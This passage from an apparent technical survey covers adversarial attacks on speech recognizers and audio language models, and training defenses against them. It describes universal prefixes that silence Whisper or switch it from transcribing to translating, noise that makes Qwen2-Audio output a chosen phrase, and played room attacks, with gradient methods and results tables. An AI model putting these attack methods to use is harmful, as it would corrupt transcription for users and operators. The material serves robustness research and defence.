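Szurley and Kolter also played attacks over the air, but only in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs nearly all echoes. *Imperio* is a better test of ordinary rooms. Schönherr and colleagues attacked the hybrid recognizer Kaldi using simulated rooms 2 to 15 meters long and wide, without taking measurements in the target rooms beforehand. They made 20 attacks per condition, left out those too distorted to play, and played each of the others five times. The table gives their results for speech recordings with 8,192 samples of simulated echo. A lower target WER means a more successful attack.

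| Real room | Reverberation time | Distance | Target WER | Attacks that produced the exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, least echo | 0.42 s | 3.0 m | 33% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, most echo | 0.65 s | 3.0 m | 69% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room | 0.80 s | 2.9 m | 40% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room, loudspeaker under a table | 0.80 s | 1.9 m | 71% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 0.74 s | 1.9 m | 55% | 1 of 20 |
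| Meeting room, loudspeaker under a table | 0.74 s | 1.4 m | 62% | 0 of 20 |
| Office | 0.64 s | 3.7 m | 74% | 1 of 20 |
| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 0.64 s | 4.3 m | 83% | 1 of 20 |

In the best condition, the laboratory with the least echo and a shorter simulated response, only 5 of 20 attempts succeeded, although an attacker can make many versions in advance and needs only one that works. The attacks were loud here too, with a segmental SNR of about 3 dB in the laboratory. Using hearing thresholds to hide the noise raised the SNR only to 5.5 dB and doubled the target WER to 70% in the room with the least echo.

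Simulating only rooms similar to the laboratory helped the attack surprisingly little. Target WER for speech rose from 42% to 65%, and exact successes across speech, music and birdsong stayed at six out of 60. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also samples random room responses. It cites an earlier report of attacks that worked from up to 6 meters away without a line of sight.

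### A newer model and a room of unknown size

These experiments used recognizers from the 2010s. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes in speech through an encoder based on Whisper's. They played noise on a Chromebook laptop and recorded it with an iPhone 15, but did not report the room or the distance.

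One of their attacks used noise alone to make the model write a chosen phrase such as "Hey Qwen". The attack never worked over the air when they optimized the noise without simulating playback, and adding random time shifts and background noise did not help. Success rose to 70% when they combined time shifts with SpecAugment, which deletes random frequency bands, and to 100% when they used all three. These percentages come from only ten sampled outputs per setting.

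Changing the sampling rate by 20% in either direction stopped the attack every time when applied to the phone's recording, but not when applied to the original digital file. However, the attacker had not prepared for this change and could add it to the simulation.

In another attack, meant to spoil transcription, the researchers optimized four seconds of noise to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech. This method requires no transcript. They then added the same noise to 2,000 LibriSpeech clips. With the noise capped at 0.1 per sample, the transcripts had a WER of 55% against the model's own transcripts of the clean clips, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. With a cap of 0.01, the rates were 28% and 21%.

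Those error rates are for digital files. For playback, Sadasivan and colleagues recorded 25 clips and reported perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the text it writes. Mean perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the attack. Individual transcripts could be badly wrong, as when "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." But perplexity doesn't measure whether a transcript is correct, so these results don't establish how much the attack raises WER when played in a room.

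### One sound for every utterance

The noise in that transcription attack is a universal perturbation, a single sound that the attacker optimizes over many recordings and then uses on new ones. The attacker can prepare it in advance and use it on live speech. Early versions had to be added over the whole utterance and lined up with it. A weakness in Whisper allows a much simpler attack.

If Whisper predicts its end-of-sentence token first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a short sound $a$ that causes this when it comes before any recording $x^{(j)}$:

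$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{J}\log P_\theta\big(\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)}\big).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the recording follows the sound. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), with each sample capped at an amplitude of 0.02. It has energy at all frequencies and probably sounds like static. Raina and colleagues computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, using about five hours of LibriSpeech, and tested it on other recordings from the same collection. Each sound silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of them. Random noise of the same length silenced none.

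The attack failed mostly on long utterances, and even then the model left out many words. For the medium-sized multilingual model, transcripts of the recordings where the attack failed averaged 43 words without the attack and 25 with it. Transcripts of the other recordings averaged 17 words without the attack.

Each sound also worked on speech unlike the audiobooks used to compute it, silencing at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers reading sentences aloud. The results varied widely when the models translated speech instead of transcribing it. The sound for the smallest multilingual model silenced 99.9% of French recordings, but the one for the medium model silenced only 10.5%.

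A sound made for one Whisper model had no effect on another. Optimizing against up to four models at once produced sounds that silenced at most two of them. This poor transfer protects a model whose weights are secret, but anyone can download Whisper's weights. A bigger limitation is that the researchers joined the sound to digital files and did not test playing it in a room.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same kind of prefix to change the model's task. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, depending on a token the operator gives the decoder. The attacker, who could change only the audio, tried to make the medium model translate while it was set to transcribe.

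For French speech, a 0.64-second prefix with an amplitude cap of 0.02 made about 43% of the output English. Raising the cap to 0.2 increased this to 62%. A 5.12-second prefix with a cap of 2.0 reached 98%, but that cap doesn't meaningfully limit loudness because it exceeds the normal range of audio samples. The output for each recording was either almost entirely in English or not in English at all. The strongest prefix produced translations from French about as good as those from Whisper's normal translation mode, but its translations from German and Russian were worse.

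*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* looked for less noticeable muting sounds for two English-only models, tiny and small. Lowering the cap from 0.02 to about 0.005 and shortening the sound to about 0.4 seconds preserved most of the effect. The study also tried to disrupt the transcript with an even quieter or shorter sound by using partial suppression, which rewards the end token anywhere among the first few tokens instead of only in first place.

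There is only weak evidence that partial suppression is better. In one comparison at a cap of 0.005, partial suppression raised the share of empty transcripts from 80% to 98% for the tiny model but lowered it from 95% to 23% for the small model, where the optimization had not converged. Most of the study's results also come from single runs.

A low-pass filter weakened the original muting attack on the tiny model, most strongly with a cutoff between 6.5 and 7 kHz. Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store audio in fewer bits, had no effect on the attack. The study did not test the filter on partial suppression or against an adaptive attacker, who could keep the sound below the cutoff. Yakura and Sakuma's attacks used only frequencies up to 4 kHz, which this filter would let through.

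### What training would have to include

To train against played attacks, a developer could put the random playback conditions inside the inner maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\,L\big(\theta,\,c(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Each $c$ is one random combination of playback effects. The experiments suggest that the effects should include room echo, background noise and a limited frequency range. They should also include random deletion of frequency bands, which made the attack on Qwen2-Audio work. Time shifts matter when the attacker plays a sound without knowing when the victim will speak. With ten random combinations per step, PGD-7 would need 70 forward and backward passes instead of seven to compute an attack.

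There may be a cheaper way, because echo acts on the speech and the attack separately:

$$h*(x+\delta)+w=h*x+\big(h*\delta+w\big).$$

An attack played through a loudspeaker reaches the recognizer as echoing speech with added noise. Training with ordinary PGD on echoing recordings would cover such attacks without averaging over rooms, as long as the budget is large enough to include that noise. But the noise in the playback experiments was far louder than the 30 dB budget that Mousavi and colleagues used for training. Ordinary PGD could also tailor this loud noise to each echo, which a real attacker can't do. Averaging over rooms takes more computation, but the model then doesn't have to resist noise that would work in only one room.

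A fixed universal sound is much easier to train against. PGD-7 computes a new attack for every recording, choosing 48,000 values for a three-second command. Raina and colleagues chose only 10,240 values for all recordings together, which took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on one A100 graphics card, depending on the model. After that, a developer can put the sound in front of any training recording with almost no further computation. The model also has a simpler task, because it has to learn to ignore one sound in one place instead of noise fitted to each recording.

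The retrained model may learn to ignore only the old prefix. Testing it with that prefix would not reveal this, since the prefix might fail simply because the weights have changed. Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks almost never transfer between speech models, even between two that share an architecture, training data, settings and random seeds. To find out whether the model has become harder to silence, the developer has to compute a new prefix against the new weights, and train on that one too if it works.

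## Computing attacks through CTC and attention losses

Attacks for adversarial training are harder to compute for a speech recognizer than for an image classifier, because the recognizer's loss depends on many predictions rather than one. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi et al., 2026) points out that these predictions depend on one another, and that Whisper picks each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

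The loss is also only a substitute for the WER. The WER has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps, when a word goes from right to wrong. An attack can therefore raise the loss a lot without changing any words in the transcript.

### The CTC loss on three frames

A CTC recognizer gives each symbol $k$ a probability $p_t(k)$ at every frame $t$. An alignment $\pi$ picks one symbol per frame, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those symbols. The loss adds up all the alignments $\Pi(y)$ that turn into the transcript $y$ after merging repeats and deleting blanks:

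$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x,y)=-\ln\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(y)}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t).$$

A recording of three frames has eight possible sequences if the alphabet contains only the letter "A" and the blank (written as a dash). Six of them give the transcript "A": A--, -A-, --A, AA-, -AA and AAA. The other two are A-A, which gives "AA", and ---, which gives an empty transcript. If both symbols have probability 1/2 in every frame, each sequence has probability 1/8, and the loss for the transcript "A" is $-\ln(6/8)\approx 0.29$.

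Listing alignments is hopeless for real speech. A sentence of 30 characters with no double letters has more than $10^{48}$ alignments over 150 frames, which is three seconds of audio for DeepSpeech. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same sum from a small table. It places blanks around the letters of the transcript and computes, for each position and frame, the total probability of all partial alignments that end there. Each entry depends only on a few entries from the previous frame. For the toy case, the forward table is:

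| Position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank before "A" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| "A" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Blank after "A" | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

A complete alignment ends on "A" or on the blank after it, so the total probability is 3/8 + 3/8 = 6/8, as before. The 30-character sentence needs a table of only 61 by 150 entries.

A backward pass then computes the probability of completing the transcript from each position, starting with the next frame. The product of the forward and backward entries is the total probability of the alignments that pass through that point. Dividing by the probability of the whole transcript gives $\gamma_t(k)$, the share of the valid probability that uses symbol $k$ at frame $t$. If $z_t(k)$ is the raw score that the network converts into $p_t(k)$, the gradient is

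$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CTC}}}{\partial z_t(k)}=p_t(k)-\gamma_t(k).$$

In the toy case, the shares for "A" are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, so the gradients are 0, −1/6 and 0. To raise the loss, the attack lowers the score for "A" in the middle frame. Backpropagation carries these gradients through the encoder and the feature extraction to the audio samples.

The two zeros point to a problem for the attacker. Suppose the attack has made the middle frame a certain blank. Only A-- and --A now give the right transcript, the loss is 0.69, and every gradient is zero. Changing the first or last frame alone doesn't change the loss. The attack can make the correct transcript impossible by making "A" certain in both frames, which gives "AA", or by ruling it out in both, which gives an empty transcript. But either way it must change both frames together, and the gradient doesn't show how. With a classifier's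 usual loss, the gradient for the correct label's score is zero only if the model is completely certain of that label. Exact ties are rare in a real recognizer, and a small random change breaks them, but an attack may still progress slowly near them.

Developers can still use the CTC loss for training. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) puts it directly into the min-max objective and approximates the inner maximum with PGD.

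### The attention loss and the previous tokens

An attention encoder-decoder has no alignments to add up. The probability of a transcript is a product over its tokens, so the loss is a sum:

$$L_{\text{att}}(x,y)=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln p\big(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},x\big).$$

Each term depends on the tokens before it. To compute the loss, developers and attackers usually give the decoder the correct previous tokens. This method, called teacher forcing, lets a transformer process all tokens in one pass and avoids differentiating through the discrete choice of a token. When the recognizer is in use, the decoder gets its own earlier output instead.

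A three-token sentence shows how far the loss and the transcript can diverge. Assume that at each step one wrong token gets all the probability not given to the correct token, and that the recognizer always picks the more likely of the two.

| Attack | Probability of each correct token | Loss | Transcript in free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.32 | correct |
| Spread over all tokens | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.53 | correct |
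| Concentrated on the first token | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.13 | wrong from the first token |

Maximizing the loss would select the spread-out attack, which causes no error. The concentrated attack causes an error and may cause more than the loss suggests, because the two values of 0.9 are conditioned on a correct first token, but the decoder now continues from a wrong one. It may recover or get every later token wrong, and the loss is the same in both cases.

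Kürzinger (2024), in *Exploring Hybrid CTC/Attention End-to-End Speech Recognition*, discusses the same mismatch for ordinary training. A model trained only on correct previous tokens (teacher forcing) encounters unfamiliar sequences in use, and its errors accumulate. In his tests on unattacked TED talks, one attention-only model had a WER of 22.4% without a separate language model, while the best attention-only result with one was 49.3%. Decoding with the language model produced repeated words and dropped passages. Kürzinger lists teacher forcing as one of several possible causes, along with weak language models and delays in the attention mechanism. The audio was the same in both cases, so the choice of tokens alone can greatly increase the WER.

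### A joint attack and its test on TED talks

Some recognizers have a CTC output and an attention decoder that share an encoder, and combine the two scores when they decode. If an attack fools only one, the other may correct the error. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses both in an untargeted attack. The attack takes a single FGSM step on the log-mel features instead of the waveform.

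The CTC part of the noise, $\delta_{\text{CTC}}$, follows the sign of the CTC gradient. For the attention part, earlier researchers had added up the losses of all tokens. Kürzinger and colleagues suspected that this diluted the noise, since disrupting one token can throw off the ones after it. They first attacked a short run of tokens, but the effect depended heavily on which run they chose. So they moved the window along the sentence, divided the gradient from each position by its size so that none would dominate, and took the sign of the sum. The joint attack mixes the two noises with a weight $\xi$:

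$$\hat x=x+(1-\xi)\,\delta_{\text{att}}+\xi\,\delta_{\text{CTC}}.$$

This formula can make the joint noise weaker overall than either noise alone, and the experiments don't control for that. Both noises change each feature by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. With $\xi=0.5$, the joint noise has full strength where the signs agree and is zero where they disagree. This may be why it did less damage. On a synthetic recording of the "Peter Piper" tongue twister, Kürzinger reports a WER of 93.8% for the moving window and 56.3% for its joint version. Adding the losses before taking the sign of the gradient would change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$. *Hear No Evil* (2022), which studies training with both losses as a defense, runs its targeted PGD attacks on a weighted sum of the two losses.

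An attack on only four tokens of the tongue twister produced a WER of 87.5%. The transcript was wrong from the first word ("either" for "Peter"), well before the four tokens, so a decoding disruption at those tokens can't explain the earlier errors. A likelier cause is the sign step, which changes every feature with a nonzero gradient by the full $\varepsilon$, however little that feature matters to the chosen tokens.

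Kürzinger and colleagues then used the attacks for training on TEDLIUM v2, a collection of more than 200 hours of TED talks. They trained small models for ten epochs (passes over the training data). After five ordinary epochs, each batch had a 5% chance of getting an attacked copy, with a random $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.3. The losses on the clean and attacked audio counted equally. They computed the attacks from the model's own transcript of the clean audio because noise computed from the correct transcript can contain traces of it, which the model might learn to use to predict the transcript.

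The best WER on the clean test recordings was 16.5%, compared with 18.3% for an existing pretrained model. Kürzinger and colleagues presented this relative improvement of about 10% as a benefit of adversarial training. But the pretrained model had a different architecture, with an encoder that processes speech in only one direction, while the new models process it in both. The 2020 experiment didn't include a normally trained version of the new architecture, which Kürzinger added in 2024. The table gives WERs for decoding with equal weight on CTC and attention and no language model.

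| Model | Clean | Attacked | White noise, 30 dB | White noise, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, one direction | 18.6% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| New architecture, ordinary training | 16.8% | 60.8% | 19.2% | 66.1% |
| New architecture, trained on attention attacks | 16.9% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| New architecture, trained on joint attacks | 16.5% | 58.6% | 18.7% | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the architecture. Compared with ordinary training, training on joint attacks lowered the WER by 0.3 points on clean speech and by about 2 points under attack. Training on attention attacks lowered the WER under attack by 4 points but did not improve it on clean speech. Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

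The test attack was also easy to compute and probably loud. It took one step, used only the attention decoder, and was the same kind of attack as those used in training. When Kürzinger converted similar attacks on another speech collection back into audio, most contained more noise than speech. So the experiment doesn't show how the models would do against quiet attacks or PGD.

For the normally trained new model, the WER under attack was 67.7% with the attention decoder alone and 60.8% when CTC had equal weight. The CTC output, which the attack had not targeted, offset some of the errors. This supports the reason for attacking both outputs.

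### Why targeted attacks take more steps

Carlini and Wagner found that a single FGSM step could make a transcript wrong but fell well short of producing a chosen sentence. Even to cause an error, it needed more distortion than an attack with many steps. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong character in the transcript, whereas a targeted attack must produce every character of the chosen sentence and no others. If each of 40 characters had an independent 95% chance of matching the target, the whole sentence would match only 13% of the time.

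Minimizing the CTC loss can also make the model more certain of characters that are already right. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the model outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the loss still falls as the model becomes more certain of the "A". To avoid this, the attacker first finds a solution with the CTC loss and records which symbol it assigns to each frame. The attacker then keeps that alignment fixed and uses a refined loss, to which a frame adds only while some other symbol scores higher than the intended one. Each character also has its own weight, so that one difficult character doesn't lead to extra noise on the easy ones.

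The difficulty of an attack also depends on the target text and the original audio. Each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion. Longer original speech made the attack easier, probably because the attacker can silence sounds that don't fit the target, but has to create new ones when the recording is short. Attacks on classical music, which contains no speech sounds, took 20,000 steps.

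Training uses untargeted attacks, which raise the loss within a few steps. A model that resists these attacks may not resist a longer one. The recognizer that Joshi and colleagues trained on PGD-7 did much worse against 500 steps than against seven.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

Most attack papers test one or two recognizers. In 2022, Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks on seven, all trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Two were attention encoder-decoders, one with recurrent layers (LSTMs) and one with transformer layers. Two more used the same encoders with CTC decoding. The other three were versions of Wav2Vec2.

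Untargeted PGD with 100 steps did less damage to the transformers than to the recurrent models, while Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with 5,000 steps did more. The table also includes a genetic attack, which uses no gradients. It keeps a population of noises and breeds the ones that raise the loss most.

| Recognizer | Targeted attack: success | Targeted attack: SNR | Genetic attack: WER (clean WER) |
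|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% (5.0%) |
| Recurrent, CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% (6.2%) |
| Transformer, attention | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% (4.1%) |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% (5.9%) |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% (3.5%) |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% (6.3%) |
| Wav2Vec2 large, 960 hours | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% (2.9%) |

Transformers appear more robust than recurrent models under PGD but less robust under the targeted attack, so a developer who tested with only one attack would get a ranking that the other reverses. Olivier and Raj had no good explanation for the reversal. The two attacks differ in aim, number of steps and optimizer, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

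The genetic attack did slightly more damage to the recurrent models, which had been the hardest to fool with the targeted attack. If those models were truly robust, an attack that ignores gradients shouldn't do better against them. Perhaps their gradients are just hard to use after passing through so many recurrent steps. The evidence is weak, though, since the genetic attack ran on only 100 recordings.

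The encoder-decoders looked more robust than the CTC models under both gradient attacks, but Olivier and Raj are suspicious of this pattern too. The encoder-decoders are also deeper, and depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making a model safer. The targeted attack, which copes better with difficult optimization, fooled the transformer encoder-decoder every time with very quiet noise. This suggests that some of the model's apparent robustness against PGD came from PGD failing to find noise that would fool it.

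An attacker can sometimes succeed without attacking the decoder. Olivier and Raj computed untargeted attacks on the recurrent CTC model and applied them to the encoder-decoder that shares its encoder, where the WER was 121% at an SNR of 25 dB. Targeted attacks didn't transfer, and the WER against the target sentence was 86%. Corrupting the encoder's output is enough to spoil a transcript, but producing a chosen sentence also requires controlling the decoder.

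### What the attacks add to the cost of training

We can estimate the cost by counting forward-backward passes through the recognizer, assuming that they all take equally long. An ordinary update takes one pass. PGD-7 takes seven to compute the attack and one to update the weights, or eight in total, and PGD-500 takes 501. For the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, this gives:

| Training | Passes per update | Audio processed in 1 epoch | Audio processed in 20 epochs |
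|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 960 hours | 19,200 hours |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 7,680 hours | 153,600 hours |
| PGD-500 | 501 | 480,960 hours | 9.6 million hours |

The last figure is about 1,100 years of audio. Fine-tuning an existing model with PGD-7 for one epoch takes only 40% as much compute as ordinary training for 20 epochs. One epoch with PGD-500 takes 25 times as much compute as those 20 epochs. Attacks this long are practical for testing a model on a few hundred recordings, but hardly for training it.

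In practice, adversarial training takes somewhat less time than counting passes predicts. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 30 hours of Polish speech with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Ten-step PGD raised the time per epoch from 0.42 to 2.91 hours for a medium-sized Whisper model and from 0.14 to 1.00 hours for a large Wav2Vec2. Both took about seven times as long, rather than the predicted 11 times or more. One likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients only for the audio, and skipping those for the weights saves roughly a third of the work in a pass. When Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper with their own method, four epochs took 20.8 hours with one attack per batch and 40.5 hours with two, so the attacks account for nearly all of the time.

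If the Wav2Vec2 times scaled linearly to 960 hours of speech, an ordinary epoch would take about 4.5 hours on that card, an epoch with PGD-7 about a day, and an epoch with PGD-500 about 57 days. Twenty epochs would take about four days, 20 days and more than three years, respectively. These figures are rough because the recordings in the two collections differ in length.

Additional steps take time but little extra memory, because the program can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. In the same measurements, peak memory rose only from 17.2 to 18.9 GB for Whisper and from 18.1 to 18.4 GB for Wav2Vec2.

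Utterance length matters much more for memory. To compute a gradient, the program must keep the output of every layer for every frame, so memory grows at least in proportion to length. Standard self-attention also compares each frame with every other frame. At 50 frames per second, a 10-second utterance has 500 frames and requires 250,000 comparisons per attention head. A 30-second utterance requires 2.25 million, nine times as many, although newer implementations avoid storing them all. Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so its encoder needs as much memory for a short command as for a long sentence.

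Developers process fewer recordings at once to fit within GPU memory. Nafez and colleagues could fit batches of four recordings for Whisper and eight for Wav2Vec2 on a 24 GB GPU. Ordinary training has the same memory limit, but adversarial training reruns each small, inefficient batch at every attack step.

### Replacing the steps with a trained network

An attacker can avoid the repeated steps by training a second network, a generator, to produce the noise in one pass. *Hearing the Unspoken* uses one to attack live speech. The attacker transcribes the first few seconds, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. The generator uses the audio and this text to compute noise for the following three seconds. The attacker trains the generator beforehand to maximize the CTC loss of Wav2Vec2.

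The generator's attack was most effective with one second of input speech and no delay, raising the WER from 2% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 dB. PGD with 40 steps on the CTC loss raised it to only 17.0% in the same three-second window, even though PGD used the whole recording and the correct transcript. With no delay, the generator also outperformed PGD for every other amount of input speech.

PGD adapts the noise to each recording, so it should have done more damage. Its lower score means that 40 steps ended well short of the most harmful noise. This PGD may have been weak. Nafez and colleagues computed attacks on public models and used them to raise the WER of undefended fine-tuned copies to between 84% and 110%, with noise of less than half the amplitude. The comparison is loose because their noise covered the whole recording and their models and languages differed. But a defender who trains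 or tests with a badly tuned PGD will overestimate a model's robustness.

It is less clear that predicting the speaker's words explains the result. With no delay, adding text raised the same generator's average WER across the tests from 15.6% to 27.9%. But when the researchers replaced the prediction with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words, WER in the best case fell from 35.6% to 23.5%, even though the transcript was more accurate than the prediction. Zero delay is also unrealistic, because the language model takes about 0.65 seconds. With a delay of one second, the averages were 17.0% with text, 14.2% without it and 12.8% for PGD.

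The generator's speed is more relevant to adversarial training than its predictions. After 15.5 hours of training on an A100 graphics card, it produces noise in about 3 milliseconds. But it learns the weaknesses of one fixed recognizer. Noise from the generator trained on Wav2Vec2 raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar CTC model, to at most 19%. During adversarial training, the recognizer changes with every update, so the developer would have to keep training the generator too.

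## Training a recognizer to resist attacks

Adversarial training requires a developer to choose a starting model, a perturbation budget, a number of attack steps and the weights to update. Joshi and colleagues made these choices for a hybrid recognizer, then tested it with attacks about 70 times as long as those in training.

### One training run

They started from a recognizer they had already trained for 20 epochs on the 960 hours of unattacked LibriSpeech. Its network was a 12-layer Conformer, a transformer with added convolution layers. They state that full adversarial training, from the first epoch on, leads to convergence problems in speech recognition, but give no details. Perhaps a model that cannot yet transcribe clean speech learns too little from speech with harmful noise added. Kürzinger and colleagues also trained normally for five epochs before they added attacks.

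The finished recognizer then went through a second, adversarial stage of training:

```
θ  ← weights of a recognizer trained on clean speech
lr ← one tenth of the learning rate used for that training

for each batch of recordings x with correct transcripts y:

    ε ← random value from 0.0001 to 0.02, uniform on a log scale
    α ← ε / 5
    δ ← 0

    repeat 7 times:                      # PGD-7 attack
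        g ← gradient of J(f(x + δ; θ), y) with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

    h ← gradient of J(f(x + δ; θ), y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − lr · h                       # training update
```

Here $f$ is the recognizer and $J$ is its training loss, which compares the score of the correct transcript with the combined score of all competing ones. The paper leaves some details open, but starting the noise at zero and drawing one $\varepsilon$ per batch are common choices. The last line stands for whatever optimizer the developer uses.

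The attack is untargeted. Five steps in the same direction take a sample from zero to the cap, which leaves two steps for corrections. The low learning rate probably keeps the weights close to values that work well on clean speech.

Drawing $\varepsilon$ on a log scale makes most of the attacks quiet. About 43% of the draws are below 0.001, another 43% are between 0.001 and 0.01, and only 13% are above 0.01, compared with half for a uniform draw. At the median of 0.0014, speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 has an SNR of at least 31 dB. The objective has no separate term for unattacked speech, so the quietest attacks have to preserve the model's accuracy on clean speech.

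### Adding a denoiser

Joshi and colleagues also put a denoising network in front of the recognizer. They used TasNet, which was originally designed to separate the voices of several speakers. Its first layer turns each window of 16 samples, one millisecond of audio, into 128 numbers. The middle layers use the surrounding audio to compute a mask that scales each of these numbers, and the last layer converts the result back into a waveform.

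In the simplest version, the denoiser learned from stored attacks. The researchers attacked the LibriSpeech training recordings once and saved the results. They limited the change to each audio sample to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and used $L_2$ limits from 0.2 to 1.9. The attacks ran for 10 to 200 steps, and the louder and longer ones were more common. Computing new attacks this long during training would have taken months.

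The denoiser $g$ turned each attacked recording $x'$ into a cleaned one, $\hat x=g(x')$, and the loss compared this with the original $x$:

$$\sum_{m}\left[\frac{\big\|\,|S_m(x)|-|S_m(\hat x)|\,\big\|_F}{\big\|\,|S_m(x)|\,\big\|_F}+\frac{1}{N}\Big\|\log|S_m(x)|-\log|S_m(\hat x)|\Big\|_1\right].$$

Here $S_m$ is the short-time Fourier transform, $m$ indexes the window length and spacing, and $N$ is the number of time-frequency points. The loud parts of the speech dominate the first term, while the logarithm gives the quiet parts more weight in the second. The loss does not use the transcript, so it rewards audio that resembles the original whether or not the remaining differences affect the recognizer's output.

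A denoiser trained this way can remove the attacks it has seen, but an adaptive attacker doesn't use those. The attacker computes the gradient through both networks with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{\delta}J=\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat x}J .$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction of change in the cleaned audio that would raise the loss fastest. Multiplying it by the derivative of the denoiser converts it into a change in the input. All of the denoiser's layers are differentiable, so the attacker can treat the denoiser and recognizer as one deeper network and compute an exact gradient. The attacker uses this gradient to find noise that the denoiser passes on or even turns into something harmful. The stored attacks contain no such noise because the researchers computed them before the denoiser existed.

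The remedy is to train the denoiser on attacks that take it into account. Joshi and colleagues started with the denoiser trained on stored attacks and ran PGD attacks through both networks during training:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J\big(f(g(x+\delta;\phi);\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the denoiser's weights. One version of the update changed the weights of both networks, while another changed only $\phi$ and left the recognizer frozen. The researchers expected freezing the recognizer to protect accuracy on clean speech, since it could not overfit to attacked speech. They also expected training to take fewer epochs this way because the denoiser is much smaller.

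### Results under 500 steps

The tests used the first 100 utterances of LibriSpeech's test-clean set, each paired with a target sentence of similar length from the training transcripts. All attacks were white-box and adaptive. Each defended system also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to its input. The table gives the results for PGD-500.

| System | Benign WER | Ground-truth WER, cap 0.01 | Target WER, cap 0.01 | Ground-truth WER, cap 0.1 | Target WER, cap 0.1 |
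|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.53% | 97.81% | 40.71% | 100.59% | 16.47% |
| Random noise only | 4.78% | 101.41% | 16.37% | 101.22% | 17.19% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.63% | 94.05% | 55.40% | 92.44% | 71.96% |
| Recognizer fine-tuned | 4.97% | 68.84% | 91.07% | 101.95% | 10.03% |
| Denoiser and recognizer tuned together | 5.17% | 62.36% | 97.94% | 96.25% | 48.92% |
| Denoiser tuned, recognizer frozen | 5.70% | 25.40% | 100.05% | 82.84% | 93.23% |

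At a cap of 0.01, the stored-attack denoiser lowered the ground-truth WER by less than 4 points, and fine-tuning the recognizer lowered it by 29. Tuning the denoiser in front of a frozen recognizer worked far better. It reduced the ground-truth WER to about a quarter, and the transcripts had almost nothing in common with the target sentences.

Freezing did not protect accuracy on clean speech, however. The frozen version had the highest benign WER of all six systems.

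It is also strange that freezing the recognizer helped so much. Training both networks could in principle leave the recognizer unchanged and find the same solution, so the gap between 62% and 25% must come from how the training went or how the test measured robustness. The recognizer may have overfitted to seven-step attacks when it was trained too, or the frozen version may be less robust than it looks because PGD has trouble attacking it.

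### Seven steps and 500 steps

The shorter attacks give a very different ranking. Each cell of the next table lists the ground-truth WER under FGSM, then under PGD-7.

| System | Cap 0.0001 | Cap 0.001 | Cap 0.01 | Cap 0.1 | Cap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4 / 6.4% | 7.2 / 25.9% | 11.6 / 63.6% | 74.8 / 95.7% | 91.3 / 97.9% |
| Random noise only | 4.9 / 4.8% | 10.4 / 10.5% | 13.1 / 65.7% | 79.2 / 94.7% | 94.5 / 97.2% |
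| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 5.0 / 5.0% | 6.0 / 5.9% | 21.7 / 40.6% | 81.7 / 92.6% | 98.8 / 95.8% |
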